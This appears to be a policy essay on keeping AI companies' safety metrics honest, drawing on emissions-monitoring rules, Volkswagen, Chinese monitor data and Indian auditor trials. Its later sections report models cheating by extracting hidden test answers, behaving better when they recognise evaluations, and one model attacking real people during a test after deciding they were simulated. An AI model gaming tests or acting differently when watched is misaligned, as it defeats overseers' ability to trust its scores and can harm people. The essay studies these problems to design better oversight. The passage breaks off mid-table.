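In this invented example, a sulphur dioxide monitor is down for 48 hours. Readings from the hours just before and after the gap average 100 ppm. Over the previous 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 140 ppm (90% of readings were no higher), the 95th percentile was 160 ppm and the maximum was 220 ppm. The highest concentration the plant could plausibly produce is 600 ppm. The last column assumes the plant actually emitted 100 ppm throughout the gap, or 20 tons in total. The tiers come from the government's online copy of the rule, eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*.

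| Monitor availability | What the plant must report | Concentration | Tons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile | 140 ppm | 28 |
| 90% to under 95% | 95th percentile | 160 ppm | 32 |
| 80% to under 90% | Recent maximum | 220 ppm | 44 |
| Under 80% | Maximum potential | 600 ppm | 120 |

In the top two tiers, the plant would use the average of the hours before and after the gap if that were higher.

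With the monitor on, the plant would have needed 20 allowances. Switching it off requires at least eight more, or 100 more if the monitor has a poor record. The gap also lowers the monitor's availability by up to about half a percentage point, which can increase the number of allowances needed for later gaps. This removes the gain from hiding ordinary emissions. It probably helps explain why plants used substitute values for only 0.9% of sulphur dioxide hours between 2015 and 2019 (EPA, 2021). The EPA also notes that plants have an incentive to keep gaps short and rare.

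The rule works less well for unusually dirty hours. If the plant expected to emit 300 ppm for those two days, switching the monitor off would let it report 140. Short gaps are even easier to exploit. When availability is at least 95%, a gap of up to 24 hours is filled with the average of the hours on either side, so the plant could emit 300 ppm for a day and report 100. A monitor with an otherwise perfect record could be down for 438 hours in a year of continuous running, or 18 separate days, before its availability dropped below 95%. Doing this on purpose would break the duty to monitor continuously, but the method for filling gaps wouldn't prevent it by itself.

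The rule does close this loophole for plants with scrubbers, the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the gas. These plants need operating data showing that the scrubber was working during the gap. Without it, they must report the maximum potential concentration, even if their monitors have a good record. A plant therefore can't hide a broken scrubber by turning off the monitor unless it also falsifies the scrubber's records.

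### Applying the rule to a missing AI evaluation

Suppose a regulator requires a weekly test of how often attacks get past a model's safeguards, and the company misses a week. The usual success rate is 3%. Over the past year, the 90th percentile was 4%, the 95th was 5% and the worst result was 7%. With the safeguards switched off, 60% of the attacks succeed. A rule modelled on Part 75 would look like this (again with invented figures):

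| Weekly tests missed in the past 52 weeks | Availability | Attack success rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | At least 96% | 4% |
| 3 to 5 | 90% to 94% | 5% |
| 6 to 10 | 81% to 88% | 7% |
| 11 or more | Under 79% | 60% |

This version leaves out the lenient treatment of short gaps. A company may skip a single test because it expects a bad result, and averaging the weeks on either side would hide that result.

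AI also needs a stricter rule for new models. A plant's recent readings are a fair guide to its missing ones because the boiler and fuel usually stay the same, but a new AI model may behave nothing like the old one, so the old model's scores can't replace missing ones. Part 75 offers a precedent. When a new sulphur dioxide monitor has no earlier valid readings, the plant must report the maximum potential concentration. The equivalent for AI would be to record 60% for every new model until the company tests it. The company can avoid this by running the test before release.

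The scrubber rule carries over too. A company that lost a week's results could report the milder substitute if its logs showed that every safeguard had been running. Otherwise, it would have to report 60%.

For a metric where low figures are bad, such as the refusal share, the value substituted for missing data should be unusually low. The regulator should clearly mark every substituted value as a penalty so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

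The substitute would still need consequences tied to the reported numbers. A power plant that reports 120 tons of emissions needs 120 allowances to cover them, but an AI company that reports a 60% attack success rate loses nothing unless something depends on that rate, such as permission to release its next model.

### What happened when China automated its monitors

Chinese cities provide unusually good evidence of what automatic reporting can change. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) covers 654 air-monitoring stations in 123 cities. Local officials used to collect the readings and send them to the central government, which judged those officials partly on air quality. In 2012, cities began connecting their stations to a national system that sent the data to Beijing in real time.

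The study compared readings from just before and just after each city's switch. Connecting the monitors should not change actual pollution, but reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The stations measured PM10 with the same equipment and method as before, and satellite data showed no jump. Officials had therefore probably been reporting figures that were too low.

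Other findings by Greenstone and colleagues support this. Sulphur dioxide showed no significant jump and nitrogen dioxide rose only 6%. Officials had less reason to alter those figures, because PM10 determined a city's pollution index more than 90% of the time. Underreporting was also not universal. Of the 74 cities the researchers could test individually, 33 showed a statistically significant increase in PM10, and underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

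Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held up under different ways of handling the weather data. They found a jump in the satellite readings for one subset of the data, but it was too small to matter and did not appear in the full sample.

The lesson for AI is indirect, because these were government monitors and the people altering the figures were officials. Automation also took control of the data away from them. The central government could check readings as they arrived, control equipment remotely and get an alert when readings from neighbouring stations didn't match. An AI company that automates its own reporting still writes the software and runs the servers, so it could alter figures in the code even if a manager could no longer quietly change them in a spreadsheet.

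### Chinese power plants and the view from space

The power plants in a Chinese study are more like AI companies, because they ran the monitors themselves. By the end of 2013, China required 14,410 firms to upload automatically recorded hourly pollution readings to public websites. In July 2014, the limit on sulphur dioxide from existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones.

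*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) examined 256 plants in four provinces. The plants' reported sulphur dioxide concentrations fell by 13.9% after the deadline for meeting the tighter standards. To check whether the air had become cleaner, the researchers used sulphur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite. The satellite can't distinguish individual smokestacks, so they limited this check to 35 relatively isolated plants, each with at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

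| Isolated plants | Fall reported by plants | Fall seen by satellite |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.8% | 18.3% |
| Areas with the 200 mg limit | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| Areas with the 50 mg limit | 50.9% | None |

(The study measures changes on a logarithmic scale, which makes large falls look larger. The 50.9% is about 40% in ordinary terms.)

The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in the area, so pollution from neighbours dilutes a real fall at one plant. The top row therefore doesn't show that plants invented half of their improvement. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of local capacity, the two measures showed almost identical falls of about 27% in the areas with the milder limit.

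Dilution is a poor explanation for the bottom row, because plants there had about the same share of local capacity as plants elsewhere. The researchers also found no sign that nearby factories had begun to pollute more. Falsified readings would explain the gap, but so would plants moving production to boilers without monitors. In that case every reported figure would be accurate, but the total would be misleading because it would omit emissions from those boilers.

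Gaps in the data also look suspicious. Some plants stopped supplying readings for an average of 19 days, saying that their pollution controls weren't working properly. In the strictest areas, these plants reported much better compliance once readings resumed. They may have adjusted the monitors, or they may have used the time to repair the controls. Under the American rule, running continuously for 19 days without data would by itself bring availability below 95%.

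There is also evidence against wholesale cheating. By their own readings, plants in the strictest areas met the old limit all the time but the new one only about half the time, and a plant willing to report anything would presumably have reported that it complied. The bottom row also rests on a small sample, 190 of the study's 901 monthly observations, or about seven plants' worth, and its margin of error is wide enough to include a real fall of up to about 19%. Karplus and colleagues call the result suggestive of misreporting, which seems right, and a result like that would justify an inspection but not a fine.

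### Cleaning the air around the monitor

Even accurate readings can mislead if people know where the instrument is. In *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used satellite data to study how Chinese cities responded after automation made the figures much harder to alter. Pollution near the monitors fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. The effect on cities as a whole was small and not statistically significant.

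Officials were fairly open about targeting the areas around monitors. Yang and colleagues found 121 government documents from 72 cities that set out measures near monitors, such as limits on coal, dust and traffic. Satellites also detected less industrial activity within three kilometres of the stations. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation, so at least some officials seem to have switched from manipulating data to controlling pollution near monitors as a way to look good.

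An AI company could do the same without falsifying anything. If the regulator's test covers English, Spanish and Mandarin, the company has a reason to fix failures in those languages first and leave Portuguese for later. The reported improvement would be real but limited to what the test covers. Drawing new test requests each time from a wider range of languages and subjects would make this strategy less useful.

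### What could serve as the satellite for AI

Satellites were useful in China because the plants and cities couldn't alter the satellite readings, and nobody needed the plants' permission to take them. No outside source of data on AI is as comprehensive, but a regulator could combine several weaker ones.

Testing a model through public access is probably the closest equivalent. The company in the earlier example reported 60 successes in 2,000 attacks, a rate of 3%. An outside tester could draw 1,000 different attacks from the same sealed pool and send them from ordinary paid accounts. If 60 succeed, the rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 7.5%. The company's own interval runs from 2.25% to 3.75%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The company may have tested a different version or used a more lenient grader, and the regulator would have good reason to ask about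 both.

Without a shared pool of attacks, the company's and the regulator's attack success rates could differ simply because one set of attacks was harder. In the Chinese study, smokestack monitors and satellites measured different things in different units, so Karplus and colleagues compared the changes in each. A regulator could also compare changes, by keeping its own private set of attacks and running it every month. If a company reports that an update halved the attack success rate, the regulator's rate should fall noticeably too, even if it has always been higher than the company's. If the regulator's rate doesn't change, the company may have fixed only what its own test measures.

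The main weakness of outside testing is that a company might identify the testers and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Testers can use many accounts and make their requests look like normal traffic, precautions that satellite monitoring of emissions doesn't need.

User reports cover far more situations than any tester could. They are good at revealing outages and needless refusals, which annoy people, but poor at revealing dangerous help, since someone who wanted instructions for a crime and got them is unlikely to complain. A count of complaints also doesn't account for how much the system is used, and a single news story could double it. The regulator would do better to use complaints to decide what to test than to calculate a rate from them.

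Incident data, such as police reports, hospital records and victims' accounts of cyberattacks, measure actual harm. Outsiders have already found incidents that companies missed, such as the German wiki case. But serious incidents are rare, they may come to light months later, and it is often hard to establish which model, if any, was involved. A year without a known incident is therefore weak evidence that a reported 95% refusal share is accurate.

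These sources are most useful when they all contradict the company's figures in the same direction. If outside tests, complaints and incidents all get worse while the reported metric improves, an innocent explanation is hard to believe. But all three work best for models that the public can use. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, was unreleased, so no outside tester could have bought access to it.

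## Selective results and models that recognise tests

An outside test can contradict a company's reported score even if the company ran the agreed evaluation correctly and recorded the result honestly. The company may have picked the best of several results or trained its model for that particular test. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### The best of ten runs

Take a model on which 3% of attacks truly succeed. If each run of the test uses a fresh draw of 2,000 attacks, the result has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of 0.38 percentage points. On average, the lowest of ten results from a bell curve is 1.54 standard errors below the true value. A company that runs the test ten times and reports only its best result will therefore report, on average:

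3% − 1.54 × 0.38 points ≈ 2.4%

This matters most near a legal limit. If the regulator allows a rate of at most 2.5%, this model has about a 10% chance of passing in a single run, but about a 67% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

Engineers can select results without bad intent. One who suspects a bug and reruns the test after every bad result, but never after a good one, will produce a weaker version of the same bias.

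Registering the test in advance removes the advantage. Before the first run, the company enters the metric's full definition in a transparency log. It then logs every run, including any that crash or are stopped early, and the regulator uses the average. Extra runs then make the figure more accurate, because ten runs cover 20,000 attacks and narrow the 95% interval to about 2.8% to 3.2%.

A company could still leave a run out of the log. The simplest safeguard is for an outsider to hold the pool of attacks, so that the company has to request each new draw and the outsider can count the requests. Attested test runs would help only if the company couldn't also run the test elsewhere.

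Companies also choose among versions of a model, and the public benefits if they release the safest one. But luck probably raised the chosen version's score somewhat, so the company should test that version again on a new sample of test questions and report the second score.

### What happened on a public leaderboard

The best evidence of selective reporting of AI test results comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. The site turns the votes into a ranking that companies advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten, the start-up Reka tested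 one, and no academic laboratory tested any.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a company that withdrew the lower score would have ranked above those four models by luck alone. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The study's simulations are less useful because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

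Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the study, arguing that any company was welcome to submit more models, so it wasn't unfair if some submitted more than others. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could test them.

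That last argument is reasonable for a public ranking, but a regulator could receive every score in confidence. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing all scores and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. New votes collected after a model's release would gradually correct a lucky score, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters.

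### Training for the test

A company can also improve its score by training on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. Similarly, a model trained on last year's attacks could do much better on a safety test without becoming much safer against new attacks.

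Sometimes the training data include the test questions, often because somebody posted them online. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model has seen 600 of the 2,000 attacks in training and learned to refuse them all, while 3% of the other 1,400 still succeed. The reported success rate is 42 out of 2,000, or 2.1%, even though a new attack still has a 3% chance of working.

Models can also find the answers during a test. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted hidden answers to software tasks instead of solving the tasks. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated those attempts. A metric's definition should therefore include a rule for counting cheating,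 set before the test is run.

### Combining fixed and secret tests

A fixed public test lets anyone repeat the measurement and follow it for years, but companies can prepare for it. Keeping the test secret makes preparation harder only until the questions leak. Companies that host their own models on Arena receive every prompt the site sends them, and they would also see a regulator's questions if the regulator sent its test to their servers. Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from such leaks, but if the new questions are harder, an unchanged model can look worse.

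A regulator could combine these approaches in a test of 2,000 attacks every quarter:

| Part of the test | Attacks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public and fixed | 500 | Long-term trends that anyone can check |
| Secret, kept from last quarter | 1,000 | Comparison with the previous quarter |
| Secret and new | 500 | Results that earlier leaks can't affect |

The tester would use each secret attack for three quarters and then publish it. If the success rate fell from 3% to 1% on the public attacks but stayed at 3% on the secret ones, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The company would probably have trained for the public attacks.

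The tester can check whether a new batch of attacks is harder by running the previous model on it too. Suppose 3% of last quarter's attacks succeeded against the old model, while 5% of the new batch succeed against the old model and 4% against the new one. Sampling error aside, the new batch is harder and the new model is safer. This comparison requires the company to keep its old model available for at least another quarter.

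### Volkswagen and accidental recognition

None of these measures helps if a system behaves well only during tests. In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that fully activated the pollution controls only when it detected a laboratory emissions test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's readings were accurate, so calibrating its instruments would not have revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the higher emissions by driving cars on roads with portable measuring equipment.

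Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to behave differently in emissions tests than on the road, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, perhaps because tests tend to look artificial. Researchers usually call this ability evaluation awareness. Investigators would then have no deliberately written code to find, and the company may not know whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

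The distinction matters for blame but much less for the metric, which would be misleading in both cases. A company that learns its model behaves better in tests and keeps quiet about it comes closer to what Volkswagen did.

### How often models recognise tests

Published figures on how well models recognise tests vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read transcripts and classify them as tests or real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, and wrongly classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as questions written like an exam.

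However, GPT-5.2 seldom mentioned unprompted that it was in a safety test. Its written reasoning did so in 26.8% of runs on one group of tests and 1.2% on another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be able to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

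Models' awareness of being tested seems to have grown. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (November 2025), a talk by Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on the institute's own testing of models before release. In one of these tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

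The 96% figure shows that the model almost always considered that it might be in a test, so a regulator can't assume that its good behaviour would carry over to real use. The figure doesn't show that the model decided it was in a test, or that it acted differently as a result. A regulator would also need to know how often the model suspects a test when it deals with real users, because a model that always suspects one might behave the same way in both settings.

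Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. An automated investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a regulator would need to know the direction and size of the effect to decide how far to trust the score.

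### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, but not always in the expected direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its results in opposite directions. The models may have been responding to what the tester appeared to want.

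In a small experiment, a newer model cheated less when it was told it was being tested, which is the effect regulators fear. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a contrived task that tempted models to cheat. When peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison used one task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. Hobbhahn had earlier reported that reducing models' awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour.

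Recognising a test affects scores differently across models and tests, so a regulator can't correct every score by a standard amount. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Declining was probably wiser than publishing a good score that nobody could interpret.

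A company shouldn't be able to exclude a failure from its metric because the model thought the situation was simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that this would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

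### Measuring real use

The most direct remedy is to grade a random sample of real conversations, much as the West Virginia researchers measured cars on real roads. The sample reflects what people ask and contains no test for the model to recognise. But it is available only after release, and privacy, grader error and rare failures are still problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring of real use with fixed tests and audits that look for bad behaviour. This makes sense because ordinary traffic may contain very few of the most dangerous requests.

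### Making tests resemble use

Before release, a company can make its tests look more like real use. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user message, had a new model write the next reply, and graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. With GPT-5.2, the test detector flagged 5.12% of the simulated conversations, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones.

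The team used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, and finalised the forecasts before looking at the real figures. In 13 cases across several releases, the frequency of a prohibited kind of content changed by at least half. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's conventional tests with difficult prompts.

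The forecasts of exact rates were less accurate. The team had registered the hypothesis that they would beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but the results didn't support it. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

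These results are believable largely because the company registered its predictions in advance. Otherwise, it could have reported the 12 successes and left out the failed hypothesis. A regulator could likewise require companies to file forecasts before every major release and the actual rates a month or two later. A company whose forecasts were repeatedly too low would have to explain why.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. A regulator could therefore make rough forecasts without a company's logs, though it would still need access to the unreleased model.

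Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and contact other services. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using copies of the original code and records of earlier responses. A model asked to pick the real run from each pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

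A test that perfectly imitates a million past conversations would probably still miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, and it can't show how people will use a new ability. Regulators will still need extreme tests for these dangers, even though models can recognise such tests more easily.

### Reporting recognition beside the score

For those tests, the company should report how often the model recognised them, and give separate scores for the runs where it did and didn't. Suppose a model mentions that it might be being tested in 1,600 of 2,000 runs, and fails in 16 of them, or 1%. In the other 400 runs it fails 40 times, or 10%. The overall failure rate of 2.8% looks fine, but the 10% rate when the model doesn't mention a test is much more worrying.

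The comparison doesn't prove that recognition caused the difference, because the attacks that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest to resist. The tester can get better evidence by running the same tasks with and without telling the model that they are a test, as both OpenAI and peralice did, and can then report the two scores together. A large difference would be a reason to give the evaluation less weight than data from real use. If there were no difference, that would be only mildly reassuring, since the model may have recognised the test without being told.

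*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that developers define recognition rates differently, so reporting them would also require a shared definition. A regulator should be careful about setting a target for these rates. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a safety test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have written about them less. If companies had to keep the rate below 20%, they could meet the target by training models not to mention being tested, and the regulator would lose one of its few warnings that a score might not reflect real use.

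## Audits, penalties and incentives to report truthfully

Secret tests and measurements of real use make false reports easier to catch, but a company may still lie if it expects to profit. If it cares only about money, it will report honestly when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from lying

Suppose an inflated refusal share lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $10 million. If the regulator has a 20% chance of catching the lie, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't be enough even if the regulator were certain to catch the lie. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which would be enough even with a 2% chance of detection. But the regulator may well not impose the maximum for one false number.

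Raising penalties costs a regulator almost nothing, while improving the chance of detection requires staff and computing power. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Anthropic secured $4 billion from Amazon alone. A regulator with so little money will be tempted to rely on rare but very large fines. This works badly if its checks sometimes wrongly flag honest companies, as checks that depend on AI graders would.

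### Lower penalties for companies that confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a regulator can save money by charging violators less if they report themselves. In their model, each company breaks a rule if the benefit exceeds the penalty it expects. An inspector examines a random share of companies and penalises every violator it finds. The regulator then offers a smaller penalty to any company that confesses before an inspection:

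penalty for confessing = chance of detection × full penalty

If a violator has a 20% chance of being detected and the full penalty is $50 million, staying silent costs $10 million on average. Charging the same $10 million for confessing doesn't make breaking the rule more attractive, and charging slightly less would give violators a reason to confess.

The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to inspect companies that confess. Suppose 30 out of 100 companies break the rule, and each inspection costs $1 million. Inspecting 20% of all the companies costs $20 million. If the 30 violators confess, the regulator can inspect 20% of the other 70 for $14 million and deter just as many violations.

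This saving almost disappears when there are only a few companies. With five frontier developers, a 20% inspection rate means one inspection, and a regulator would probably want to inspect all five. Speed is a better reason to reward confessions in AI. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill can help people limit the damage, and so can early news of stolen model weights or an agent that has escaped its test environment.

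The model also limits the penalty to what the violator can pay, and assumes that this amount is at least as large as the harm. A rich AI company could pay any sensible fine for a false refusal share, so the legal maximum matters more than its wealth. But the assumption could fail for a catastrophe, which could cost more than any company owns. Kaplow and Shavell make the assumption to rule out cases where the best policy is to inspect everyone, but that may be the right policy for a handful of companies that could cause enormous harm.

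Inspections in the basic model never make mistakes, which is unrealistic for AI. Suppose an inspection misses 40% of violations and wrongly accuses 10% of honest companies. A company that breaks the rule and stays silent now expects to lose $6 million, so the penalty for confessing has to fall to $6 million. An honest company expects to lose $1 million through false accusations. Obeying the rule then saves a company only $5 million, half as much as before, and the regulator would have to double the penalty or the number of inspections to restore the original incentive.

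Kaplow and Shavell also point out that if the discount persuades every violator to confess, the only people the inspector goes on to punish are innocent people found guilty by mistake. An AI regulator should therefore have a second, independent team grade the evidence before it imposes a large penalty, and should require proof that the company knew its figure was false.

A company that admits a safety failure may lose sales as well as pay a fine. If it would lose $4 million in sales, the regulator has to cut the fine for confessing from $10 million to $6 million to keep the total cost at $10 million. If it would lose more than $10 million in sales, even waiving the whole fine won't persuade it to confess. This is a good argument for keeping some reports confidential, at least until the company has fixed the problem.

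Discounts for confessing don't help if the company doesn't know what happened, as with the OpenAI agents that outsiders found on a German wiki. They also save the regulator little work when it has to keep watching anyway. In Kaplow and Shavell's example, police need just as many officers at the roadside even if some drivers announce that they plan to speed. Similarly, the regulator must check a continuous data feed every week whether or not anyone confesses. Discounts are therefore more useful for incidents and hidden failures than for routine metrics.

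In a version of the model with several kinds of violation, the best policy is to inspect companies most often when they report no violation. A regulator might instinctively inspect the company with the worst numbers instead, which would punish honest reporting.

### How many records an auditor must check

If a share f of a company's records is false, an auditor who checks n of them at random has this chance of finding at least one false record:

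1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 5% of a large set of records are false and every check of a false record exposes it. Twenty checks then have a 64% chance of finding at least one false record, and 59 checks have a 95% chance. These chances are nearly the same for 10 million records as for 10,000.

These few checks reduce the penalty needed to deter a lie worth $10 million from $50 million at a 20% chance of detection to about $15.6 million at 64% and about $10.5 million at 95%. Less reliable checks require a larger sample. An auditor who recognises a false record only 60% of the time needs 99 checks to reach a 95% chance of detection.

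Random checks are much less likely to catch the company if it falsifies only the records that matter most. Suppose it has 10,000 test results and changes only the five that decide whether it may release a new model. The chance that 59 random checks find one of the five is about 3%, so the penalty would have to exceed $340 million to deter the company. A 95% chance of detection would require about 4,500 checks, almost half of the records.

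The auditor can do much better by choosing the records that important decisions depend on. If 50 results decide the release, checking all 50 takes less work than checking the random sample and covers the results the company had most reason to change. The auditor should still check some of the others at random, or the company would know which records were safe to falsify. Recurring checks in trusted hardware could cover every record, but only for questions a program can answer.

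### What happened when Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

Auditors who depend on a company for work may not look for false records at all. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's regulator. They studied 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to the new system.

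Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. At most plants, the required measurements cost more than that, so auditors probably invented some readings. Independent engineers found 59% of their airborne particle readings at these plants over the legal limit, while auditors reported 7% over it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

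Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, half of them within ten days of the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

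Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. The new system didn't eliminate false reporting, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

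Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system account for part of this figure, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It warned of closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants just above it. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to fear an honest audit.

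The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, and warn that the results might fade if the engineers who repeated the measurements began to collude with auditors.

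### Which parts could work for AI

The central pool would probably be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge every frontier developer a fee and pay the auditors from the pool, so an auditor wouldn't lose a customer by reporting bad news.

Repeat measurements might work even better for AI than for factories, because a saved version of a model stays the same, while a plant's pollution can change between visits. A second team could rerun a random 20% of the auditor's tests on that version and regrade the same replies, without telling the auditor which tests it had picked.

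Paying auditors for accuracy is riskier. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same chemicals with the same methods, but two honest AI graders may disagree about whether a reply is dangerous. Paying auditors to agree with the second team would reward them for guessing its opinions. A regulator could limit accuracy pay to facts that are easy to check, such as whether the auditor tested the right version and counted every run.

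Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can audit a frontier model, and learning how a company's systems work takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in markets like this. A company could also reasonably object to an auditor that worked for a rival, so the regulator would need to exclude auditors with such conflicts before making the assignment.

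India has since required random assignment of auditors nationally through the Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules also allow the government to ban auditors who falsify data, but they leave fees to later guidelines. They include audits assigned by the company itself among auditors' duties, which is somewhat at odds with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Random assignment was only one part of what the researchers tested in the Gujarat trial, which matters to anyone copying the trial for AI.

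### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest auditor can miss a lot if the company shows it very little. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Higher levels require longer audits and more access to the company. Brundage and colleagues also give their own rough estimates of the costs.

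| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
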